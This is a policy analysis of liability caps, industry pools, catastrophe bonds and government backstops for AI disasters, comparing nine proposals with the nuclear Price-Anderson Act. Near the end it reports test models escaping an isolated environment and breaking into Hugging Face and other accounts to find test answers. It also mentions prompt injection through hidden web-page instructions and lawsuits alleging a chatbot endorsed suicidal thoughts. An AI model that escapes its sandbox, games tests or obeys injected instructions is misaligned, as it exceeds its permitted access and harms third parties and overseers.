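The victim loses $800,000 under the cap, even if the company could have paid it, whereas the company still owes that money under the lower policy limit.

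One advantage of the cap over lower policy limits is that it would reduce payments only after a very large event, so a company with an isolated $1 million accident would still have full coverage. But insurers can also separate isolated accidents from shared failures themselves. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers, for now, exclude losses caused by a failure at the company that supplies the model. An insurer could then keep its $1 million limit for other accidents. The shared failure would be uninsured, but victims would keep their claims against the companies responsible.

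The case for a statutory cap therefore has to rest on something a policy limit cannot do. A cap might make it feasible to require full insurance. Without one, the amount developers could owe would have no ceiling, so no insurer could sell a policy large enough to cover it. A $15 billion cap would at least define how much insurance they needed, although that would be 50 times the coverage OpenAI reportedly has. But Congress could instead require a fixed amount of insurance and leave liability above it unlimited. States do this with car insurance, where drivers have to carry a minimum but can owe far more.

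Another possible reason for a liability cap is to keep the developer solvent. An insurer pays only up to the policy limit, and the developer is liable for the rest. Nuclear suppliers said they would not accept that risk. The largest AI developers have raised very large sums without a cap, which suggests that unlimited liability has not kept investors away, though smaller companies may find it harder to raise money without one.

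The company's solvency could also matter to people with routine injuries. If the $200 billion disaster bankrupts the $20 billion company before the burned child's family collects its $3 million, the family receives about a tenth of it. With a $15 billion cap on liability for the disaster, the company has $5 billion left and can pay the family in full. But the disaster's victims receive $5 billion less, most of which stays with the company's shareholders.

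## AI proposals that combine caps, pools and government backstops

Since 2024, lawyers and researchers have published at least nine plans for paying the victims of an AI catastrophe. Most borrow different parts of the Price-Anderson Act. One plan clearly caps what victims can recover, and another follows the Act's nuclear model closely enough that it might. The other seven would raise money from developers, insurers, investors or taxpayers, and none depends on a cap.

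An injured person needs to know which events trigger the plan, who is liable, whether the law caps recovery, who pays each layer of the loss, and what happens to claims outside the plan.

### A cap far above what developers own

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) sets out the most developed plan with a cap. The plan would apply only to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or "easily could have caused" them. Lawmakers could identify such events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon), or the people and objects affected. Trout does not choose among these tests or set a dollar threshold.

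This trigger includes near misses, so it is broader than the test for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, which requires substantial damage. Three Mile Island did not meet that test. Suppose an AI system comes close to shutting down a regional power grid but injures only one resident, who loses $3 million. Trout's definition could cover that event, so a single injury claim could fall under rules written for catastrophes.

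This would help the resident in some ways, because the developer would be liable however careful it had been and would lose most of its defenses. It could still argue that she had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage afterward. But she could sue only the developer, even if the utility that installed the system had been careless too.

Price-Anderson directs claims toward the company that operates the reactor and away from the manufacturer. Trout would instead direct claims toward the AI developer and away from its customers. He argues that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than their customers can, especially as systems act more independently. Trout and colleagues note that exclusive liability typically governs only whom victims can sue, so the developer could still seek reimbursement from a careless customer.

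Trout would cap what the developer owes. Without a limit, he argues, insurance would be prohibitively expensive because the possible losses are so large and uncertain. He also wants premiums to stay affordable because advanced AI may benefit people who never pay its developers. Bankruptcy already limits what any company pays, so he would set the cap well above developers' expected ability to pay and require them to carry insurance. He mentions $200 billion as a point beyond which raising the cap would probably reduce AI development without making companies more careful.

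A $200 billion cap would rarely reduce what victims receive, because it would matter only if losses exceeded $200 billion and the developer and its insurers could have paid more than that. Trout considers $20 billion the most insurance any company can buy. With that much insurance, the $20 billion company could pay $40 billion toward the $200 billion disaster, and Anthropic, with its $131 billion, could pay $151 billion.

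However, a cap that high does little to make the risk insurable, since no private insurer would sell a $200 billion policy. Lawmakers who wanted developers to insure their full liability would have to choose a much lower cap, and the amount matters more to victims than whether there is a cap at all. With a cap of $20 billion, the victims of a $200 billion disaster caused by Anthropic would collect $20 billion instead of $151 billion.

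Under Trout's plan, other law governs harms that are not critical occurrences. A statute could make this explicit with a savings clause, a provision stating which existing claims the new law does not affect.

Henson (2025), in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, also starts from Price-Anderson. She proposes a government-backed insurance program with its own pricing model and public oversight, because AI losses do not fit insurers' usual methods for setting premiums. Her examples include risk management tools in health care and self-driving vehicles. A crash or a medical error usually injures one or a few people, so her program could cover routine injuries as well as disasters.

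If the program had a cap, the cap's effect on injured people would depend on whether it limited the total paid for each event, as in the nuclear system, or each person's award, as in the vaccine program.

### Making other developers pay

Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that the rest of the industry would pay whatever a developer could not pay after a catastrophe. He takes the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, which make insurers cover the claims of an insolvent member. The payments would resemble the retrospective premiums in the nuclear system.

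The simplest rule would be for the other companies to start paying when the responsible company can't pay any more. Friedman sees a drawback in waiting that long, because the company might be close to an important safety discovery, or its staff and technology might end up with a less responsible competitor. He therefore also considers having the others pay once losses reach a fixed dollar amount or a percentage of the company's resources, or when a public agency decides they should. If they paid before the company failed, it could have to repay them over time.

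Friedman's plan would still use existing law to determine who was liable, and victims would have to win their cases first. He acknowledges that the plan would accomplish little if courts rarely held developers liable. It does not cap what victims can recover.

Each company's share would depend on its risk, which a formula could estimate from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects bank deposits, already uses risk formulas to set what it charges banks.

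Suppose the $20 billion company pays everything it has to the victims of the $200 billion disaster, and four other developers have to cover the remaining $180 billion. If the formula assigns them 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, they owe $72 billion, $54 billion, $36 billion and $18 billion. A company worth $15 billion would fail even with the smallest share, and the others might have to cover its unpaid $3 billion. Friedman's outline puts no ceiling on these payments, but a legislature could add one.

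The burned child's $3 million claim would normally proceed as it does now, since the company could pay it without help. But if the disaster bankrupted the company first, she might recover a smaller share of her claim than the disaster's victims would of theirs. She would receive about a tenth of what she was owed from the bankruptcy, while the pool would collect money from other developers to pay the rest of the victims' claims. A statute could avoid this by having the pool also cover the failed company's other injury claims.

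Developers could also share losses by agreement. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), who work for the AI insurance company AIUC, propose a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. They argue that courts are slow and poorly equipped for AI cases, and that lawyers settle most cases without an expert investigation of what went wrong. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and fund safety research that all members could use.

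Nuclear companies already have such an arrangement. Members of their mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, must join an industry body that inspects plants. Trout recounts that when one utility ignored this body's warnings, the body sent them to the company's board and the NRC, which led to the removal of the utility's top executives.

The mutual's policies would define which losses it covered, and members' premiums and capital would fund the payments. A policy limit would cap what the mutual paid without capping what the developer owed. A contract among developers also could not take away an outsider's right to sue, so the burned child's family could still pursue its claim. Any coverage from the mutual would make a judgment easier to collect.

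The main difficulty is that an AI mutual would have few members. The nuclear pool spreads a maximum of $15.76 billion over 95 reactors, or about $166 million each. Five developers would have to pay about $3.2 billion each to raise the same amount. They might also use similar methods and share the same flaw, so several could need money at once.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes group insurance as the next plausible private arrangement for industries whose members face similar AI risks. Members would share the cost of routine losses and buy reinsurance for larger ones.

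### Selling the risk to investors

Reti and Weil's *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes another source of private money, catastrophe bonds issued by AI developers. Insurers already use these bonds to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them interest each year. If a disaster met the bond's definition, the entity would release some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that amount.

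The definition could rest on any of these triggers:

| Trigger | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Damages that a court awards | Payment matches legal liability | Victims may wait years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI system seizing resources above a set level | Quick payment | The event may not match the actual harm |
| Total AI losses across the industry | No need to decide which company was responsible | A careful developer shares the cost of others' failures |

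Reti and Weil suggest combining the triggers. For example, a measurable failure could move the money into escrow, and a court ruling could then release it.

They estimate that a bond would lose 2 percent of its value in an average year, equivalent to a total loss once every 50 years. Investors would want extra interest of four to six times that 2 percent, because nobody can estimate the risk precisely. The developer would therefore pay 10 to 14 percent of the bond's value each year, made up of 2 percent for the expected loss and 8 to 12 percent in extra interest. The rate would also depend on an independent index of the developer's safety practices.

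If five leading developers each spent $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. Each company's equal share would be only $70 million to $100 million of protection, compared with the $300 million of conventional insurance that OpenAI has reportedly obtained. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, especially if regulators required coverage. Even $5 billion would cover only 2.5 percent of the losses in the $200 billion disaster.

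Several things could slow that growth. A disaster large enough to trigger the bonds would probably also lower the price of technology stocks, so investors could lose money on both. Trout and colleagues point out that the bonds are expensive because investors have to put up the full amount in advance, and that they supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber coverage. Developers also know far more about their systems than investors do. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* adds that there is no established AI measurement to use as a trigger.

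Bonds do not change liability law, so victims would sue the same companies under the same rules, with no new cap. People with routine injuries would be unaffected unless a bond's terms included their claims.

### Putting government money on top

Losses of $200 billion would exceed any private arrangement of this kind. Trout and colleagues therefore sketch a tower of coverage in which private sources pay first and the government pays the excess. The private layers could include a developers' mutual and catastrophe bonds. The sketch does not specify a trigger, and its proportions are only illustrative.

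They would consider making developers strictly and perhaps exclusively liable for certain catastrophic harms. Ordinary insurance would continue to handle smaller losses, such as leaked customer data or bad financial advice. In discussing these rules, they do not propose a cap on compensation, but they raise the possibility of limiting punitive damages. Scholars disagree about limiting punitive damages. The law professor Gabriel Weil, for instance, would expand them so that a company pays for a catastrophe it narrowly avoided.

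CSIS recommends a similar structure but would have Congress prepare it in stages. The government would first build a database of AI incidents, because lawmakers need to know what losses to expect before they can sensibly set the size of a backstop. The backstop would cover losses beyond each company's own coverage and an industry pool. CSIS mentions about $500 million for each company's coverage and tens of billions for the pool, close to the figures in the nuclear system. Its recommendation does not include a cap on victims' claims.

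Applied to the $200 billion disaster, with a pool of $30 billion, these layers leave a large bill for taxpayers:

| Who pays | With the company's liability capped at the two private layers | Without a cap |
|---|---|---|
| The company's insurance | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| The responsible company | Nothing | $20 billion |
| Industry pool | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Government | $169.5 billion | $149.5 billion |

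Victims receive full compensation in both cases, but the cap shifts $20 billion of the cost from the company's shareholders to taxpayers. With a full government backstop, taxpayers therefore have as much reason as victims to care about a cap.

A backstop of this size has a value even in years without a disaster. CSIS says it would cost nothing if the disaster never came, but that counts only actual payments. If the disaster had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the government's expected cost with the cap would be about $1.7 billion a year. The backstop would be a subsidy unless developers paid for the protection.

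Both plans also overstate the government support that Price-Anderson now provides. They describe the federal government as a backstop above the industry's layers of coverage, but federal indemnity for large reactors ended in 1982. An AI program that committed public money in advance would be closer to the original 1957 Act.

CSIS recommends that a statute creating a backstop define the kind of model failure covered, the total losses needed to trigger it and the official who decides whether an event qualifies. Under the federal terrorism insurance program, that official is the Treasury secretary. CSIS illustrates the danger of vague wording with a dispute of about $1.4 billion between the drug company Merck and its insurers, who argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied to a 2017 cyberattack. They settled only in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear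 the case.

The plans differ on when the government should commit to a backstop. Trout and colleagues favor acting before a disaster. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers excluded terrorism, and airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance requirements in their loans. Congress created the terrorism insurance program in 2002. They argue that a government that acts earlier can ask developers for something in return, such as better security, more disclosure or regular payments. CSIS prefers to collect data first, which would make the backstop easier to price, but a disaster could happen before Congress acted.

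Politics may determine which proposals governments adopt. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* rates a government backstop as having the most capacity for extreme losses but the weakest near-term political support, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments and insurers to cooperate.

The terrorism program also offers a way to gather information while Congress waits. Since 2016, the Treasury Department has held an annual "data call", in which it describes a hypothetical attack in detail and asks insurers to estimate what they would have to pay. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes using this method for severe AI risks. This would show where insurers are exposed before real losses occur, though the estimates would depend on how realistic the scenarios were.

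### Charging developers for government protection

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a mandatory federal program for disaster losses, called the AI Disaster Insurance Program. It would apply to any company that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power, adjusted for improvements in efficiency. The company would pay a fee for each training run.

Trout's proposed program would cover the disasters that the government chose to include and leave out other claims. Developers alone would be liable for the covered disasters, even without proof of fault. The outline does not cap what victims could recover.

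Trout wants the fee to reflect risk, which federal nuclear fees did not. Under Price-Anderson, the government set its indemnity fee by multiplying a reactor's maximum power by a fixed amount, so a well-run plant paid as much as a badly run plant of the same size. But the people who know most about an AI model's risks usually work for the developer, which would have to pay the fee. Trout proposes surveying experts regularly, including those at the developers, and rewarding honest answers.

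He would use Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

Suppose the survey asks how likely a particular model is to cause the $200 billion disaster within a year:

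| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 percent | 30% | 25% | −0.18 |
| From 0.1 to 1 percent | 50% | 45% | −0.11 |
| Above 1 percent | 20% | 30% | +0.41 |

The experts who answered "above 1 percent" earn the most. The full method also rewards accurate predictions. It works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who privately considers the risk high will expect more people to say so than others in the group expect. That person can therefore expect to earn the most by answering honestly, provided that most of the others do too.

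Developers have a reason to lie about the risk, since a lower estimate means a lower fee. One solution is to ignore a company's own answers when calculating its fee, so that understating the risk would help only its competitors. Trout would also make sure most respondents were independent experts, fine companies that colluded, and reward people who reported them.

The fee would depend heavily on the experts' estimates. If the $200 billion disaster has a 1 percent annual chance of happening, the expected loss is $2 billion a year, or a tenth of the example company's value. At 0.1 percent, it is $200 million a year. The scoring method can encourage experts to report what they believe, but they could still be wrong about an event that has never happened. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

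Some of the money would support safety research through quadratic financing, a method that gives larger public grants to projects with more private contributors. Under its standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project that received $4 million from one developer would get no public money. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million in total, including $12 million from the government.

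Trout designed the indemnity partly for disasters so severe that nobody could pay afterward, including human extinction. For those disasters, the fee would work only as a tax on dangerous activity, because no government would be left to compensate anyone.

### Stetler's pool for recurring losses

Most of these plans reserve shared money for disasters, but Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, would use an industry pool for "recurring, non-catastrophic losses". Developers of the most advanced models would have to buy private liability insurance, and federal reinsurance would cover rare and extreme losses. His precedents include crop insurance, medical malpractice and nuclear power. In the published version, Stetler also expects the system to help officials detect new dangers earlier.

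Stetler's pool could therefore affect routine AI injuries more than any of the catastrophe funds. It would pay claims often, whereas the nuclear pool has never paid one. The three layers determine who finances a loss and do not by themselves cap a victim's award. But lawmakers could connect the pool to victims in very different ways.

If the pool reimbursed companies or insurers for what they owed, the burned child could still win $3 million, and the pool would help ensure she was paid. If the pool instead replaced her lawsuit with payments like those of the vaccine program, she would receive $1.25 million but would not have to prove fault.

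Routine losses may not need a pool, since insurers handle frequent, independent accidents well. The case for a pool would be stronger if the new AI exclusions left many small businesses without coverage, because it could then pay their injured customers.

### Where the comparison with reactors fails

Plans based on Price-Anderson assume that an AI catastrophe would resemble a reactor accident. A reactor operates at one site under one license, and after Three Mile Island the NRC could measure how much radiation had crossed the site's boundary. But an AI model may run in thousands of businesses at once, and a model that anyone can download may run on computers its developer doesn't know about.

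When harm doesn't occur at a single site, it is harder to say what counts as one event. Suppose a defect in a medical model leads to 2,000 wrong doses over 18 months, each causing $3 million in losses. The total is $6 billion, but each patient has what looks like an ordinary malpractice claim, and some may settle before anyone notices the pattern. A trigger based on total losses could retroactively reclassify these claims as part of a catastrophe.

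AI systems also have many contributors. One company may train a model, another may build a product on it, and a third may use the product with its own data and instructions. Trout and colleagues add that an outsider can divert a system by hiding instructions in a web page, and that the page may have changed or disappeared by the time investigators look for it. Exclusive liability would spare victims from having to work out which party was responsible, but it could make a developer pay for an accident it had little control over.

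The same complexity makes it hard to decide who should belong to a pool. Every reactor operator needs a license, so the government has a complete list. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* notes that it is hard to decide which insurers belong in a pool that covers AI users. A pool limited to leading developers would be easier to define but would leave out smaller companies whose products also cause harm.

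Causation may be the hardest problem. The Substack writer aashishreddy observes that Price-Anderson could rely on a clear chain of events from a reactor's failure to the harm. But if someone uses a model's answers to help make a biological weapon, several other steps come between the model and the victims. A court might find the connection too remote to hold the developer liable.

Even under strict liability, victims would still have to show that the AI system caused their losses. Many Three Mile Island residents lost because they could not prove causation, even though their claims involved a single plant and one kind of hazard. For AI, aashishreddy suggests requiring developers to disclose enough to reconstruct what happened and having the law presume causation in some cases. The vaccine program's table of injuries already creates a similar presumption. Trout and colleagues doubt that investigators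 will soon be able to explain a model's decisions by examining its internal workings, because the tools are immature and developers want to protect trade secrets.

A nuclear-style trigger could work reasonably well if a model that controls power stations failed at hundreds of sites on the same day, because operators would probably have records of its commands and the damage would be easy to see. It would fit poorly where harm spread slowly through many separate decisions.

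### Why a pool does not need a cap

Price-Anderson limits how much each pool member contributes, how much the responsible company pays, and how much victims can recover. A legislature could adopt any of these limits without the others.

A pool needs a limit on contributions, because otherwise an accident at one company could bankrupt all the members, as the example of Friedman's plan shows. But the limit can apply only to the other developers, while the responsible company remains fully liable.

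Suppose four developers each owe at most $10 billion after the $200 billion disaster, so the pool can pay $40 billion. A cap might also limit total payments to $60 billion. What victims collect then depends on how much money the responsible company has:

| Assets of the responsible company | Victims collect with the pool and no cap | Victims collect with the pool and a $60 billion cap |
|---|---|---|
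| $20 billion | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| $100 billion | $140 billion | $60 billion |

The four other developers owe no more than $40 billion in any of these cases, so the cap doesn't make their contributions more predictable. The cap makes no difference to victims if the responsible company has $20 billion, but it costs them $80 billion if the company has $100 billion.

Governments can limit their own promises in the same way. A statute could commit up to $50 billion of public money and let victims pursue the company for the rest. Governments can also require insurance without capping liability, as they do with car insurance. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recommends requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at stake would judge the risk.

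The better argument for joining a cap to a pool is that developers might agree to pay for one another's accidents only if Congress limited their own liability in return, much as nuclear companies accepted retrospective premiums under a law that already protected them. Such a bargain could benefit victims if the pool added more money than the cap took away. Victims would collect $60 billion in both examples, which is $40 billion more than they would otherwise collect from the $20 billion company but $40 billion less than from the $100 billion company.

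### The nine plans compared

The rows for Henson and Stetler include conditions where the result would depend on how closely lawmakers followed a precedent.

| Plan | Trigger | Who is liable | Cap on victims' recovery | Who pays | Other claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout: capped liability | A critical occurrence, including a near miss | The developer alone, without proof of fault | Yes, well above developers' expected ability to pay | Required insurance and the developer, up to the cap | Ordinary law |
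| Henson: government-backed insurance | Losses from the AI technologies it covers | One insured party for everyone, if it copies Price-Anderson | Yes, per event, if it copies Price-Anderson | A government-backed insurance program | Could include routine health care and vehicle injuries |
| Friedman: shared residual liability | A catastrophe beyond the company's ability to pay, or another threshold | The company that existing law holds liable, then other developers | No | The company, then other developers according to risk | Ordinary law |
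| Trout, Kvist and Dattani: developers' mutual | The terms of the mutual's policies | Existing law decides | No | Member companies | Ordinary law |
| Trout and colleagues: layered tower | An AI catastrophe, not yet defined | Possibly the developer alone, without proof of fault | None proposed, but possible limits on punitive damages | Private layers, then the government | Ordinary insurance |
| CSIS: staged backstop | A defined model failure with losses above a threshold, certified by an official | Existing law decides | None proposed | Company coverage, an industry pool, then the government | Ordinary insurance |
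| AI Frontiers: catastrophe bonds | A court award, a measurable event or total industry losses | Existing law decides | No | Bond investors, up to the value of the bonds | Ordinary law |
| Trout: government indemnity | Disasters that the program covers | The developer alone, without proof of fault | None set | The government, which charges developers fees | Ordinary law |
| Stetler: three-layer insurance | Recurring losses for the pool, extreme losses for federal reinsurance | Developers must insure their liability | Not part of the three layers | Private insurers, an industry pool and federal reinsurance | The pool could finance routine claims, or replace them if it copied the vaccine program |

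## How a cap meant for catastrophes could reach routine AI injuries

A cap meant for catastrophes can affect a routine injury claim when the law counts the injury as part of a catastrophe. The injured person may then have to share a limited sum with everyone else the event harmed. Rules that often accompany a cap may also prevent her from suing other defendants, replace her state's law or rule out punitive damages. As the nuclear cases show, those rules can cost her money even if total losses never come near the cap. If the injury is not counted as part of a catastrophe, a $15 billion cap does not by itself affect a $3 million claim against a company that can pay it.

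### When 12,000 small claims count as one catastrophe

Suppose an AI model controls heating systems in homes and equipment on the power grid. A defect makes the heaters malfunction and injures 12,000 people, who lose $150,000 each, or $1.8 billion in total.

A statute defines a catastrophe as more than $1 billion in total losses from one defect and caps liability at $15 billion. The 12,000 claims, at $150,000 each, total $1.8 billion, so all of them enter the scheme. Because that total is far below the cap, every claimant can receive the full amount. If the scheme also spares claimants from proving fault, they are better off than they would be in ordinary lawsuits.

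Yet none of these claims is large. If the defect had injured 6,000 people, losses would have been $900 million and each person would have had an ordinary claim under state law. The 6,667th injury takes the total past $1 billion and puts everyone's claim under the catastrophe rules. Someone hurt in January could be close to a settlement when injuries in the autumn change the rules for her case. Lawmakers could leave pending cases under the old rules, but a person's rights would then depend on how quickly she had sued.

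A real proposal counts injuries in a similar way. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a bill for state legislatures that would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Under Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, any of these would qualify:

- At least 100 deaths, or substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, from a single event or over any 12 months.
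- More than $1 billion in property damage over any 12 months.
- Significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of something else vital to the state's security, economy, public health or safety.

The 12-month count of deaths and injuries covers "one or more AI models" from the same developer and does not require a common defect. A hundred people could die in unrelated accidents involving several models, and each death would count as part of a catastrophe.

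This broad trigger helps victims because the bill has no cap. People who meet it gain a no-fault claim, and Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains that they keep their existing claims too. In a capped scheme, the same wording would hurt victims by putting isolated injuries under a limit meant for disasters. A legislature that borrowed the definition for a cap would need to narrow it, at least by requiring a single cause.

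### When the fund runs short

Now suppose the same defect also shuts down parts of the power grid, and utilities and businesses lose $40 billion. Claims total $41.8 billion, but the cap is still $15 billion. If everyone receives the same fraction of their loss, each injured person collects:

$150,000 × 15 ÷ 41.8 ≈ $53,800

Each person loses about $96,200 because of damage to other people's property. Their own injuries are exactly what they were before.

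Without the cap, a company worth $100 billion could have paid everyone in full, so the cap costs each injured person the whole $96,200. The $20 billion company from earlier examples could have paid 48% of what it owed, or about $71,800 per person, so the cap costs each person about $18,000.

Several changes to the statute would protect injured people. The table covers the case in which the $20 billion company pays the capped amount itself, with no insurance or pool.

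| Rule | Each injured person collects | Share of grid losses paid |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $71,800 | 48% |
| Cap with equal sharing | $53,800 | 36% |
| Cap with bodily injuries paid first | $150,000 | 33% |
| Cap that covers only losses above $1 million per claimant | Up to $150,000 in an ordinary lawsuit | 38% |
| Cap with a savings clause for bodily injury claims | $53,800, and up to $96,200 more in an ordinary lawsuit | 36% |

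Paying for bodily injuries first is the simplest solution here. The injured hold only about 4 percent of the claims, so paying them in full costs the utilities and businesses about three cents on each dollar they lost. It would work less well if injuries made up most of the losses. If the defect had injured 500,000 people, each with a $150,000 claim, their claims would total $75 billion, and each person would receive only $30,000 even with priority.

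A per-person trigger keeps small claims out of the scheme. After paying $15 billion toward the grid losses, the company has $5 billion left, which is enough to pay all 12,000 injured people, but they have to win under ordinary law. If the lawyer takes the same share either way, a lawsuit for $150,000 is worth more on average than a guaranteed $53,800 only when the chance of winning is above about 36 percent.

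The per-person trigger can also leave the most seriously injured people with less compensation than people with smaller losses. Someone with losses of $900,000 stays outside the scheme and might recover the full amount, while someone with losses of $1.1 million falls inside it and receives about $410,000. Lawmakers could avoid this by excluding all bodily injuries from the scheme.

A savings clause lets people accept the scheme's payment and then sue for the rest. To be useful, it must both preserve their claims and exempt the damages from the cap. The Price-Anderson Act, for example, generally keeps state injury law for nuclear accidents but still caps total liability. A savings clause that also let the utilities and businesses sue for the rest of their losses would be too broad, because the company would again owe $41.8 billion and the cap would have no effect.

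Victims may also have to wait. Nuclear law allows only 15 percent of the cap to be spent before a court approves a plan for dividing the money. Under the same rule, the 12,000 people and the businesses would at first share $2.25 billion, with about $8,100 going to each injured person. A heater victim who cannot work might accept a poor settlement because she needs money before the court approves the plan.

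A shortage in the fund could even affect people the defect didn't harm. If a fund had replaced lawsuits for all AI injuries, the child burned after following a smart speaker's advice would have to collect her $3 million from the same fund as the victims of the grid failure. If she could still sue, she could collect from the speaker's maker no matter how little was left in the fund.

### What the chatbot lawsuits could lose

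Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots are the clearest test of these rules, because each family has an ordinary claim but many blame the same product.

One of the earliest lawsuits ended without a ruling on who was responsible. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal court in Florida dismissed the case in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies also agreed in principle to settle suits by other families.

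The cases against OpenAI are still pending. In February 2026, a California court consolidated 12 of them before one judge, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine v. OpenAI* among the cases. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' case against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

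The group of lawsuits had grown to 33 by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one, a father in Lebanon blames ChatGPT for the death of his 15-year-old son (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law and leave the families to prove negligence. The families argue that it is a defective product because the company designed it to encourage emotional intimacy at the expense of safety. Axios notes that a European Union directive due to take effect in December 2026 will make it easier to bring claims over defective commercial AI software.

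To win, the families want to show that the same design choices harmed many users. Under a capped scheme, a company seeking the cap's protection could use that evidence to argue that all the deaths belong to one catastrophe. If each claim were worth $3 million, the 33 lawsuits would total $99 million, and it would take 334 such claims to exceed a $1 billion trigger. A trigger of 100 deaths would be much easier to reach.

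Even if the deaths counted as one catastrophe, a $15 billion cap would not reduce the awards, because it would take more than 5,000 claims of $3 million each to exceed it. Two other rules pose a greater risk to the families.

Families' product liability, negligence and wrongful death claims over AI injuries rest mainly on state law. If Congress made a federal compensation claim the only remedy for harm from advanced AI models, families might lose any state claim that the federal law did not replace. The federal law would cover even a single death if it defined harm as broadly as nuclear law does, where one person's cancer is enough.

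Such a clause could also stop states from suing. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June. Those cases would survive or fail depending on whether Congress displaced only claims for compensation or all state actions over the same conduct.

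**Limits on punitive damages.** Suppose a jury awards a family $3 million in compensation and $9 million to punish the company for ignoring repeated warnings. A law that bars punitive damages for any harm from an advanced model would take away three-quarters of the award, even though the company can afford all of it.

Limiting punitive damages makes sense when many victims share a fund, because one victim's punitive award can reduce what others recover for their actual losses. If the businesses harmed by the grid failure won $40 billion in punitive damages, and those counted equally with actual losses, each heater victim's share would fall from $53,800 to about $27,500. This problem does not arise when a family sues a solvent company on its own. A statute could therefore leave punitive damages unlimited until a court found that claims were likely to exceed the cap, or require them to be paid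 only after everyone's actual losses.

### Losing the right to sue anyone else

Exclusive liability can make a shortage much worse. Suppose a local heating company with a $5 million liability policy installed the faulty system for 20 of the injured people and ignored an alarm during testing. Under ordinary law, those 20 could sue both the heating company and the AI developer.

If the statute makes the developer alone responsible, the victims can collect only $53,800 each from the capped scheme. Their combined shortfall is $1.92 million, which the heating company's insurance could easily have covered. The cap and the exclusive liability rule each seem tolerable alone, because the installer could pay the amount above a cap, and an uncapped developer could pay for harm the installer caused. Together, the two rules leave the victims unable to recover the shortfall from anyone.

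Exclusive liability simplifies victims' claims and means that businesses along the supply chain don't all have to insure against the same accident, but it is easier to defend when the responsible party can pay in full. Lawmakers could keep most of these advantages and still let victims sue other careless companies if the developer's payments fell short.

The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill takes a milder approach. It exempts cloud providers, universities, ordinary users, and businesses that use or distribute a model, but only from the new strict liability. Any liability they have under other law remains. The heater victims could therefore sue the developer without proving fault and sue the installer for negligence. The bill also makes all the major developers that contributed to a model jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the full amount from any one of them.

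A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, covers harm of any size. It would extend joint and several liability to companies that distribute or use a defective model, if their own conduct helped cause the harm. In the heater case, the victim could collect all $150,000 from the installer, which could then ask the developer to pay its share. This helps victims but is hard on small businesses, which might have to pay first and then pursue a much larger company. The bill partly addresses this by voiding contracts that require these businesses to cover the developer's liability.

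### Hugging Face and the accident in between

Some AI accidents will be much larger than one person's injury but far smaller than a $200 billion disaster. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated computer environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) said the models were looking for the answers to the test and had also got into four accounts on other services. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

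Hugging Face has not sued, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release a full record of what the models did and to provide $100 million in computing power for building cyber defenses, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The request does not measure the company's losses, but as a rough guide to scale, $100 million is a tenth of a $1 billion trigger.

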